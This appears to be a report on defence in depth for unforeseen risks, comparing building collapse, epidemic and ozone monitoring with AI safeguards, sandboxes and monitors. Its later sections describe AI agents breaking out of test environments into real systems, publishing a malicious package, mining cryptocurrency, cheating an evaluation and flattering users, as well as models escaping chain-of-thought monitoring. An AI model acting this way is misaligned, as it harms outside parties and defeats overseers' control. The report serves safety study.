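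- Social shirking: guards may watch less carefully because they expect a colleague to notice anything wrong.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

Each added guard raises the chance that the force includes an insider. If each guard has a 0.5% chance of being willing to help thieves, a force of ten has about a 5% chance of including at least one who would, and a force of twenty has nearly a 10% chance. Whether the larger force is still safer depends on how much harm one insider can do and how much better twenty guards are at stopping outsiders.

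The replies mostly accept that these things happen but question how much they matter. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* added that more guards could weaken each guard's sense of being a valued member of a team, and reported some evidence from interviews that problems of this kind had appeared at American plants after 2001. But Bunn concluded that the arguments show only that a plant must think carefully about the size of its guard force. They don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards, which Bunn notes Sagan acknowledged.

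*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a generic security system as it gained guards and found support for two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

The effect of an additional safeguard depends largely on what it has the power to do. If a vault opens only when two guards turn their keys, one corrupt guard can't open it, and requiring a third key makes theft harder still. But if any guard can open it alone, adding guards makes theft easier. Similarly, an AI monitor that can only block an agent's actions can cause delays and false alarms, while one that can overrule other safeguards and approve an action can mistakenly allow harm they would have prevented.

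### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai asked which ways of making AI models safe are likely to fail under the same conditions. They chose seven techniques, all of which work through a model's training or design:

- Human feedback: the usual safety training, based on people's ratings of the model's answers.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
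- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two models argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined result.

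They then listed seven conditions that could defeat many techniques at once. Developers might refuse to accept the expense or loss of performance that safety requires. Models might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or several models might collude. The others are emergent misalignment, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and a model that draws the wrong general lesson from its safety training and behaves badly in new situations. They used existing research to judge whether each condition could undermine each technique, making 49 judgements in all.

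| Technique | Cost | Ability | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | weak | weak | – | weak | weak | weak |
| AI feedback | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Debate | unclear | weak | – | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Representation engineering | – | – | weak | – | – | – | weak |
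| Scientist AI | weak | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | weak | – | unclear | unclear | – | – | weak |

"Unclear" marks points on which Dung and Mai are undecided or on which their text and summary chart differ. For example, they describe iterated amplification in the text as possibly prone to faking and collusion, but mark it in the chart as prone to neither.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest safeguards to use, and all fit into the usual way of building a model. They share five weaknesses, and all rely on someone being able to judge the model's answers. A developer who combined them might count three layers of protection and find that a model good at faking defeats them all.

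Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a model faking good behaviour, which representation engineering may miss, and representation engineering doesn't rely on anyone judging answers. Together they leave only the wrong-lesson problem without a clear defence. But Dung and Mai caution that no one has shown debate working in the training of a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of the common weaknesses, but their cost gives companies a reason not to use them.

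Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to a model learning something other than what its training was meant to teach. This weakness appears in situations unlike those in training, where unanticipated risks are also most likely to arise, so these techniques are less likely to protect against risks they weren't designed for.

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A mark in their table means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, so two techniques with the same mark could still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also deliberately picked conditions that might affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely to appear in the results. They left out monitoring, pre-release tests and other safeguards outside the model, which they consider promising partly because they work so differently.

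Their advice to researchers is based on the fact that safeguards can miss the same dangers. If a company already has a safeguard that misses 10% of dangers, a second one that misses the same 10% adds no protection. A second one that misses half of all dangers, but independently of the first, would cut the share that both miss to 5%.

### How often AI safeguards fail together

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it a key unanswered question whether the safeguards around AI agents fail independently enough for defence in depth to work. Experience with ordinary software is discouraging. Some engineers commission several versions of a program from separate teams, hoping they won't contain the same bugs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's test of this idea, in which the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures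 were independent. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a newer experiment with AI-written programs, in which a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the versions had been independent.

AI models that check other models' work have the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a study by Kohli of nine leading models from seven families. As a panel of judges, they carried only about as much information as two independent votes. The usual formula for this, if every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, is

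independent votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Nine judges are worth about two independent votes when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3 votes. A developer can't find the shared errors by looking for disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that an error common to all the judges survives averaging and can't be detected from their scores. Unanimous approval may therefore mean only that every judge missed the same problem.

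*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much different kinds of safeguard overlap. The test used 1,119 actions an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these, 560 were dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were AI models that judged the action. Alone, the rules missed 75 dangerous actions, and two of the AI judges missed 59 each.

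| Safeguards combined | Expected misses if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 6 | 29 |
| The same two and a third from the same company | 1 | 26 |
| The rules and one AI judge | 8 | 7 |

When one judge missed an action, the other missed it too about half the time. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of roughly 46%. The third judge caught only three of the 29 actions that got past the first two, leaving 26, whereas the rules and a single judge together let through only seven. Judges from different companies showed no clear advantage over judges from the same company.

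Yang could not determine why the judges overlap. They may share a weakness, or some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. The good result for the rules rests on small numbers, and Yang stresses that a failure to detect overlap does not establish independence. Yang also did not test the safeguards against an attacker who adapts to them. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

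In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around small language models, singly and together, and included attackers who adapt. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than would be expected from their individual results if they failed independently. Their failures overlapped, but the researchers could not attribute the overlap to the way particular safeguards work.

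One part of Yang's test comes closer to an unanticipated danger. It contained 87 dangerous actions in areas the standard rules did not target, such as cloud services, and the rules missed 46 of them. Each AI judge caught at least 43 of those 46. The rules had complemented the judges well on dangers the rule writers knew about, but in these unfamiliar areas the judge provided nearly all the protection.

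Yang also tried adding rules written for cloud services. The new rules reduced the rule set's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that had slipped past any group of three judges. A developer who tested only the rules would have seen a clear improvement, even though the full set of safeguards was no better than before.

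## Limiting how far a failure spreads

When a danger gets past every safeguard, the harm depends on how far the failure spreads. Containment means using barriers to limit that spread, whatever caused the failure. Designers can build these barriers without a complete list of dangers, but they need to know how damage can pass from one part of a system to the next.

British engineers took up this problem after a gas explosion. On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in east London, struck a match to light the cooker, and leaking gas exploded and blew out the walls of the corner flat. The tenant survived. The walls had supported the flats above, which fell and broke the floors below until one corner of the tower had collapsed from top to bottom. Inside Housing's *The LPS files* reports five deaths, though other accounts give four.

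Builders assembled Ronan Point from factory-made concrete panels, without a frame. In a building like this every slab carries load, so one failed joint can start a progressive collapse. According to Building's *What went wrong and why*, the public inquiry concluded that most engineers working on tall blocks of this type had not considered the problem. It recommended tying the panels together with steel at the joints, and using layouts that gave the load another path if part of the structure failed. According to Hansard (1968), the housing minister told Parliament that the government fully accepted the findings on the cause.

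### Removing one column at a time

New regulations followed in 1970. Engineers had previously asked what might strike a building, such as a gale, and made it strong enough to withstand that. Now they also had to ask whether a tall building would stand if any one column or wall were missing. In current English guidance, the check works roughly like this:

1. The engineer deletes one column, or one length of load-bearing wall, from a calculation of the whole building.
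2. The engineer applies the load that the building would probably carry during an accident, which is its own weight plus part of the usual load from people and furniture.
3. The engineer works out whether the remaining parts can carry this load by another route.
4. If some of the floor would fall, the engineer measures how much. The guidance accepts a loss of up to 15% of a storey or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, if the damage goes no further than the adjacent storeys.
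5. The engineer puts the deleted part back and repeats the check for every other column and wall.

The check starts with a column already removed, so it applies whatever the cause. A gas explosion, a lorry or a builder's mistake can each remove the same column and leave the beams above with the same gap to span.

That gap is demanding. For a simple beam under an even load,

greatest bending = load per metre × span² ÷ 8

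Suppose two 6-metre beams meet at a column and each carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The maximum bending moment in each is 20 × 36 ÷ 8 = 90 kilonewton-metres. If the column is lost, the two must act as one 12-metre beam, and the maximum rises fourfold to 20 × 144 ÷ 8 = 360 kilonewton-metres. A safety factor of 2 would not cover that increase. If the beams only rest on the column and are not tied together, they will fall without it, however strong they are. The Ronan Point inquiry therefore emphasised the joints.

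The check removes one part and leaves the rest intact, so it can miss failures that damage several parts at once. The Oklahoma City bomb broke three columns, and a bad batch of concrete could weaken every column in a building.

The rules also keep part of the older approach of designing against one known threat. If a building can't stand without a particular column, the engineer may keep the column and make it strong enough to resist a pressure of 34 kilonewtons per square metre, a figure that comes from the explosion at Ronan Point. Engineers objected at the time to the explosion's influence on the rules. The Institution of Structural Engineers complained in *Institution's comments to the Ministry of Housing and Local Government* (1969) that the ministry had taken the evidence on gas explosions too literally. The following year, an MP speaking for members of several engineering institutions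 asked Parliament to annul the regulations (Hansard, 1970), but they stayed in force.

### When strong connections spread a collapse

Strong connections help a building pass the member-removal check, but they can also let a falling section drag down its neighbours. Makoond, Setiawan and colleagues (2024) tested a way to prevent this in *Arresting failure propagation in buildings through collapse isolation*. At the Polytechnic University of Valencia, they built a full-size, two-storey concrete building measuring 15 by 12 metres and loaded the area around one corner with almost twice what European codes specify for an accident.

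In the first phase, the researchers slowly removed two columns, one on each side of the corner column. Building codes don't require engineers to consider a loss this severe. The building moved only slightly, because the beams, slabs and columns around the gaps took over the load.

In the second phase, they suddenly removed the corner column as well. The corner fell and pulled on the rest of the building, which swayed about as far as engineers allow for in an earthquake expected once in 2,500 years. Then the connections broke along a line the designers had planned, and the remainder stayed up. It was permanently damaged, but people could have got out.

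The planned break line works because the designers put the strengths in a particular order:

force needed to bridge a small gap < strength of the connection < force that would break the column

If bridging the gap left by a small failure takes 100 kilonewtons and a column breaks at 200, a connection that breaks at 150 will hold after a small failure but snap in a large one before it can pull the column over. An engineer who strengthened the connection to 250 kilonewtons out of caution would increase its safety factor but remove this protection, because the column would break first.

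The researchers simulated the same building with the full-strength connections that current codes recommend. That version also survived the loss of two columns, but collapsed completely when it lost all three. They did not build it, so the contrast between partial and total collapse relies on a simulation. The software had predicted the real building's behaviour well, so the result is believable for a building of this type and size.

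It is less clear how well break lines would protect a tower. They stop a collapse from spreading sideways, as gaps between sections seem to have done by luck at the Pentagon in 2001. At Ronan Point the floors fell on top of one another, and a vertical break line does not protect the floors underneath.

The same group later removed three columns suddenly from a full-size steel building. Nearly half of the building survived while the rest collapsed, according to the group's own announcement, B-Resilient's *ENDURE Project Achieves Major Milestone with Full-Scale Partial Collapse Test*. This shows that a steel frame can also separate.

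Break lines also require more foresight than the simple check. José Adam, one of the Valencia researchers, told ZME Science (*How a lizard tail inspired a new building system that sheds parts*) that engineers have to assess many possible failures with detailed simulations that few of them use. They have to anticipate which columns might fail together, though not what would destroy them.

### Reserves that no designer planned

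Some structures survive the loss of a part in ways their designers didn't count on. Reyes-Suárez, Buitrago and colleagues (2025), in *Latent resistance mechanisms of steel truss bridges after critical failures*, looked for this in truss bridges, which carry their load through a lattice of steel bars. The researchers, many of them from the same group in Valencia, built a scale model of one span of a real railway bridge. They cut nine bars one at a time, testing the bridge under its most unfavourable normal load and repairing each bar before cutting the next. Then they used a computer model, checked against these tests, to simulate 222 losses throughout the span.

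Under normal loads, the bridge could survive the loss of any one main component. It did so through some combination of six mechanisms that engineers do not use when they design an undamaged bridge:

- the panels of the damaged truss bent out of shape;
- the bridge's cross-section skewed, which passed load to the undamaged truss on the other side;
- the whole span twisted;
- the parts on either side of the damage turned as if on a hinge;
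- the span bowed sideways;
- neighbouring bars bent to carry load across the gap.

In ten of the cases, the researchers also increased the load on the damaged bridge until it collapsed. They ran nine of these tests only on a computer and one both on a computer and in the laboratory. The bridge carried between 1.8 and 3.0 times its normal load before it collapsed.

This is a fairly pure case of incidental protection, but it has limits. Several of the mechanisms work only if the joints can pass bending from one bar to the next. Losing one of the bottom bars, which the load stretches, reduced the bridge's remaining strength the most, while losing a top bar or an upright made the eventual collapse more sudden. A damaged bridge that stays standing may still be dangerous, since the loss of a floor beam could derail a train.

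B-Resilient's *Our Pont3 project work in Nature* contrasts the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which collapsed in 2007, with the I-40 bridge in Memphis, which stood for a long time with an undetected major fracture. American investigators traced the Minneapolis collapse to undersized plates at the joints. When a joint fails, several bars lose their connection at once, and the load can no longer follow the path that the hidden mechanisms need. The laboratory tests cut single bars and left the joints whole, so they provide little evidence about a failure like the one in Minneapolis.

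### Containment for AI systems

Developers of AI also use barriers that don't depend on knowing what will go wrong. They test models in sandboxes, which should have no connection to anything else. They give an AI agent only the permissions its task needs. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database, which it couldn't have done if it had only been able to read the database. Developers also keep networks separate, so that someone who breaks into the payroll system can't reach the model's weights from there.

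A security team can check these barriers by picking one account and assuming that someone or something harmful controls it. The team lists everything the account can reach, including any passwords stored there, then everything those passwords open, and continues until the list stops growing. As in the member-removal check, the result is the same whatever caused the failure.

Suppose a sales agent is given access only to email. If one message contains the password to a file store, and a file there contains the login for the computers that train models, the agent can reach all three, even though each permission looked harmless to whoever granted it.

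In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users first, so an unforeseen flaw reaches fewer people and does less damage before the developer can withdraw the model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in their own software.

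A small group from a private online forum got past that barrier on the day of the announcement, according to a report described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access along with other methods, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking. The restricted release still limited exposure by keeping the model from the general public, but it did not confine access to the users Anthropic had chosen.

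### Test machines left open to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious failure that came to light that summer. In the tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the machines connected.

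Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

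The test machines had no access to Anthropic's own sensitive systems or customer data, but nothing separated them from everyone else's systems. The barrier protecting Anthropic may have been sound, but these incidents hardly tested it, because the models were looking for their target elsewhere.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, to confirm the block before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests it had run in its own sandboxes and found that models had used various configuration mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. This is modest evidence that a sandbox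 can contain a failure even when it is partly misconfigured.

### What Cathedral's agents reached

In October 2026, AI agents belonging to Cathedral, a security startup, got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was testing Anthropic under a programme for outside researchers. The agents found a way in through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

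Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports from Cathedral's draft account that the agents reached salary and job-offer information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, adds that these systems held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic says the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

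Separation plausibly explains this limit. Before the intrusion, Anthropic had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic also says Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software directly and failed. If so, Anthropic's core systems were harder to enter than the business software around them.

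But there are at least two other explanations. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity and that it shut off access the same day, so the agents may have run out of time. Cathedral says it deliberately minimized its access to data, in which case its agents may never have looked for a path to the weights. The companies disagree about how fully Cathedral disclosed its testing, and Chowdhary notes that nobody has independently settled the matter.

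The outcome fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, a tester would have to start from the same business accounts, with permission and enough time, and try to reach the weights. Until someone does that, it is known that the intrusion did not reach the weights, but not whether a barrier stopped it.

### Where the comparison with buildings fails

A building's parts do not look for a way out. A falling floor pulls on the connections beside it, and a weak connection at the other end of the building may never matter. An AI agent with a task to finish can try one route after another. If each of *n* possible routes has an independent chance *p* of being open, then

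chance of at least one way out = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each route has a 1% chance of being open, an agent that tries 100 routes has a 63% chance of finding at least one open. The Claude model that published the package needed an account on the registry, which required an email address. Getting an email address seemed at first to require a phone number. The model tried to raise money for a phone number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one.

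An agent may also escape through a flaw that nobody knew about. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*). The environment was isolated, but the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A list of everything an account can reach would have missed this route, because such a list includes only the connections and flaws that the security team knows about. A sandbox that contains today's model may therefore fail to contain a more capable one.

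A sandboxed model doesn't need a gap in the sandbox to persuade someone, because it can still show them text. During a test, it might convince an engineer that flawed software is safe, and the engineer would then install it outside the sandbox.

The comparison with buildings also fails because information can be copied. Engineers can calculate what a falling part of a building will land on because its weight is in one place, but information can be in any number of places at once. The package registry's security systems removed Claude's booby-trapped package after about an hour, but by then one of the 15 systems had sent its passwords to Claude, which used them to get further into a security company's network. The company could change its passwords, but the owner of stolen model weights can't disable the copy, which keeps working even after the owner has fixed the security flaw that allowed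 the theft.

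## Detecting failures that nobody was looking for

Barriers can limit the damage from a failure, but somebody still has to notice it. A signature monitor detects features of known threats, as antivirus software does when it compares files with a list of malicious programs. An effect monitor detects something that many different threats would cause, such as unusual network traffic. A smoke alarm is an effect monitor that responds to a fire whether it was started by a cigarette, a faulty plug or something nobody has thought of. It won't respond to carbon monoxide leaking from a boiler, because the leak produces no smoke.

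In early March 2020, for example, New York City's emergency departments were seeing more patients with flu-like illness even though influenza was declining, according to *Detection and Genetic Characterization of Community-Based SARS-CoV-2 Infections*. Tests for influenza alone would have suggested that the flu season was ending. The count of sick people showed that something else was spreading when the city had confirmed only 26 cases of COVID-19, although it couldn't identify the cause.

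### What false alarms cost

Effect monitors produce many false alarms, because harmless events often have the same effects as dangerous ones. Suppose an AI company watches a million agent runs a month for unusual network traffic, and ten of the runs involve serious misbehaviour. The monitor catches 90% of those, but it also flags 1% of the harmless runs, perhaps because an agent downloaded a very large file:

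real alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ 10,009 ≈ 0.09%, or about one in 1,100

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about ten full-time people to find nine bad runs. A signature monitor for one known attack might flag only ten harmless runs a month, which one person could check in two hours. But if only three of the ten bad runs involved that attack, the monitor would miss the other seven.

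The company could add a second check that dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones. That would leave about 100 false alarms and eight real ones, a manageable number. But the second check has to distinguish harmless runs from harmful ones, so whoever builds it needs some idea of what harm looks like. It could dismiss a new kind of misbehaviour that the first monitor had flagged.

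Anthropic used two stages like this after its models broke into real systems from misconfigured test machines. Its original search had missed some test runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. In the second stage, Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

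That is 2.3 million flagged transcripts for every incident, far too many for people to read. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method would catch incidents of a different kind, which Claude might not have recognised as serious.

### The flu study that found COVID-19

In January and February 2020, American officials mostly tested people for the new coronavirus if they had travelled from an affected area or met someone known to be infected. This worked like a signature monitor, because officials looked for the virus where they expected it. A person who caught the virus from a neighbour with an undiagnosed infection didn't fit the criteria.

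The Seattle Flu Study was better placed to find such a person. Its researchers had been collecting nasal swabs around the city since November 2018, many from people with coughs, fevers and other symptoms that dozens of infections can cause. They began testing swabs for the coronavirus on 25 February 2020. The New York Times' *‘It’s Just Everywhere Already’* (2020) reports that they soon got a positive result from a local teenager who had not recently travelled.

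Bedford, Greninger and colleagues compared the genetic sequences of 455 virus samples from Washington state (*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state*, 2020). Of these, 384 probably descended from a single arrival from China. The virus had been spreading around Seattle for three to six weeks before anyone detected it in a person who hadn't travelled.

The swabs alone would not have been enough, because the study's usual laboratory tests covered up to 26 known pathogens and the new virus was not initially among them. Researchers could add a test for it because scientists had published its genetic sequence in January. The study therefore combined the two approaches, since researchers chose people by their symptoms and then looked for a signature that nobody knew when the study was designed.

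The study's founders had not anticipated this particular virus, but they had apparently thought about new outbreaks in general, so the discovery was not entirely a lucky by-product of flu research. GeekWire reported that they wanted to study how influenza spreads, but *Impacts of human mobility on the citywide transmission dynamics* gives the purpose as better detection and control of epidemics and pandemics. This makes the study a weaker example of accidental protection, but a more useful one for anyone designing a monitor.

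### Flagged readings over Antarctica

NASA's software kept its satellite's low ozone readings over Antarctica and flagged them as possibly wrong, according to Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. British scientists, who measured ozone from the ground, announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. A popular story says NASA missed the hole because its software threw the low readings away. McPeters called this a myth in a reply to the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who published it in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

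The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and other faults spoiled some of them. The software therefore flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead). This threshold was reasonable because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

When the team processed the readings for October 1983, the number of flags jumped. A check for bad data had detected a real change in the atmosphere, because a faulty sensor and a severe loss of ozone can both produce very low readings. Nobody could have investigated every flag, but random faults would not usually cause a sudden increase over one region in one season. Looking for clusters of flags is one way to get useful information from a monitor with many false alarms.

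The team still had to find out whether the sensor was at fault. It compared the satellite readings with those from the South Pole, the only ground station whose data it had. The station had reported a normal 300 units, which was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, write that new data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The NASA team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

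The faulty comparison explains only part of the delay. About 22 months passed between the October 1983 readings and NASA's first public presentation of them in August 1985. Eight months passed before the data were processed, partly because computers were slow. Checking took another four months, and the other ten were between confirmation and the conference. Faster processing or earlier publication could have saved more time than a correct figure from the South Pole.

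In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, Gavin Schmidt (2017) mainly blames poor communication between research groups. One of the British scientists wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low readings at their station. The letter went to a centre that worked with balloons and rockets, not to the satellite team. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that reaching the satellite team would have helped much at the time, because the satellite data for that month were still unprocessed.

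Joseph Farman, who led the British team, was more critical of NASA's monitoring. In an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, he said NASA had flagged roughly 70% of its October data and "no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters say their team found the problem within hours. They are defending their own work, but the December 1984 summary supports their claim that they noticed it before the British paper came out.

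Scientists had expected chlorofluorocarbons to damage the ozone layer, but only by about 1% a decade, with the first effects about 40 kilometres up. They were surprised by how much ozone had disappeared, how quickly and where. A crude check for implausible readings worked, and a monitor designed only to track the expected decline might have been less useful.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

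Ordinary security software revealed unexpected behaviour in an AI model developed using Alibaba's cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how its developers used reinforcement learning to train it to carry out software tasks. The agent ran code in what they believed was a closed environment.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns that suggested cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

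The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used its tools to run code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had used the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

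The firewall was there to catch intruders and misconfigured machines. It also caught the agent because connections to other computers had to pass through the network, whoever started them. The first warning came from the firewall, not from the developers' usual graphs of training progress. But a firewall would probably not have detected the agent quietly writing bad code, since that need not cause unusual traffic.

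The training records were as important as the firewall alert. Without them, the developers might have spent weeks looking for a human intruder. The records are good evidence of what the agent did, but weaker evidence of why. *Let It Flow* describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but the records alone cannot establish that.

The developers later created training tasks with hidden security traps and examples of an agent completing them safely. For example, a task might include a shortcut that requires changing protected system files. These tasks should help with dangers similar to the ones the firewall revealed. To detect a different kind of unexpected danger, the team would again need a monitor that didn't depend on its list.

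### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's tests helped much less when the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

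Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding and conversation. It also ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users but included questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A small group of ordinary users tried the model and seemed to like it. The results of the behaviour tests generally looked good too, but no test required for release specifically measured sycophancy.

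The user trial shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied on such ratings and on which answers users preferred. If people tend to like flattery, training will produce more of it and the result will look like an improvement in the trial. This is a common-cause failure, because the same preference that distorted the model could also make the problem harder to detect in the trial.

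Some expert testers, whose job was to talk with the model and judge whether it behaved as it should, reported that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had revealed the problem, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Public use revealed what earlier monitoring had missed, so people encountered the problem before OpenAI recognised it.

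Strictly speaking, sycophancy was an anticipated risk. OpenAI had discussed it, its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems, but the company had no test for it that could stop a release. The testers' unease is still relevant to unanticipated risks, because they noticed a problem they couldn't name, which a test with a fixed list of questions can't do.

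It is hard to know how much weight such unease deserves, because OpenAI's account describes one occasion when the testers were right but not how often they felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. OpenAI should have taken this warning much more seriously if the testers rarely object, but if they object to every second update, their objections carry little information.

### Translating a model's internal activity

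Monitors that read an AI model's answers and written reasoning may become less useful as models improve, because a monitor can't find evidence of a bad plan in the text if the model never writes the plan down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

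Some tools search a model's internal activity for a specific pattern, such as one associated with deception. These signature monitors work only for dangers the developer anticipated. Tools that translate internal activity into words are more promising for unanticipated risks, because nobody has to choose the possible translations in advance.

One such tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how strongly a small change in each input to a calculation affects each output. The lens averages many of these tables to get one for each layer of the model. Roughly speaking,

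readout = average table × the layer's internal activity

The readout shows which concepts the model is representing at that point. Suppose a model gives a customer an ordinary answer while the readout contains words such as "test" and "pretend". An investigator might suspect that the model represents the customer as fake, even if nobody had planned to look for that.

But the readouts are imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in a text add noise to the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar internal activity, calculates a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It also removes words that appear to be spurious. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

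This kind of filtering has the same problem as the ozone flags, because a word that looks like noise may be the first sign of something new. Developers can reduce the risk of missing it by keeping the discarded words and checking whether their number suddenly changes.

A company with millions of conversations also can't have its staff read every translation. It would need another program to pick out the worrying ones, and that program would need some description of what is worrying. If a translation contains evidence of a problem that the description leaves out, the program could overlook it.

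Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team, which develops these tools, does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is fairly convincing because the team might be expected to favour its own tools. The tools could still be valuable as an additional safeguard, because they may catch what a monitor of written answers misses.

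Readouts of a model's internal states may also be more useful after an incident than during one. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong has far fewer transcripts to examine and has time to check a doubtful readout against other evidence.

### Who can act on an alarm

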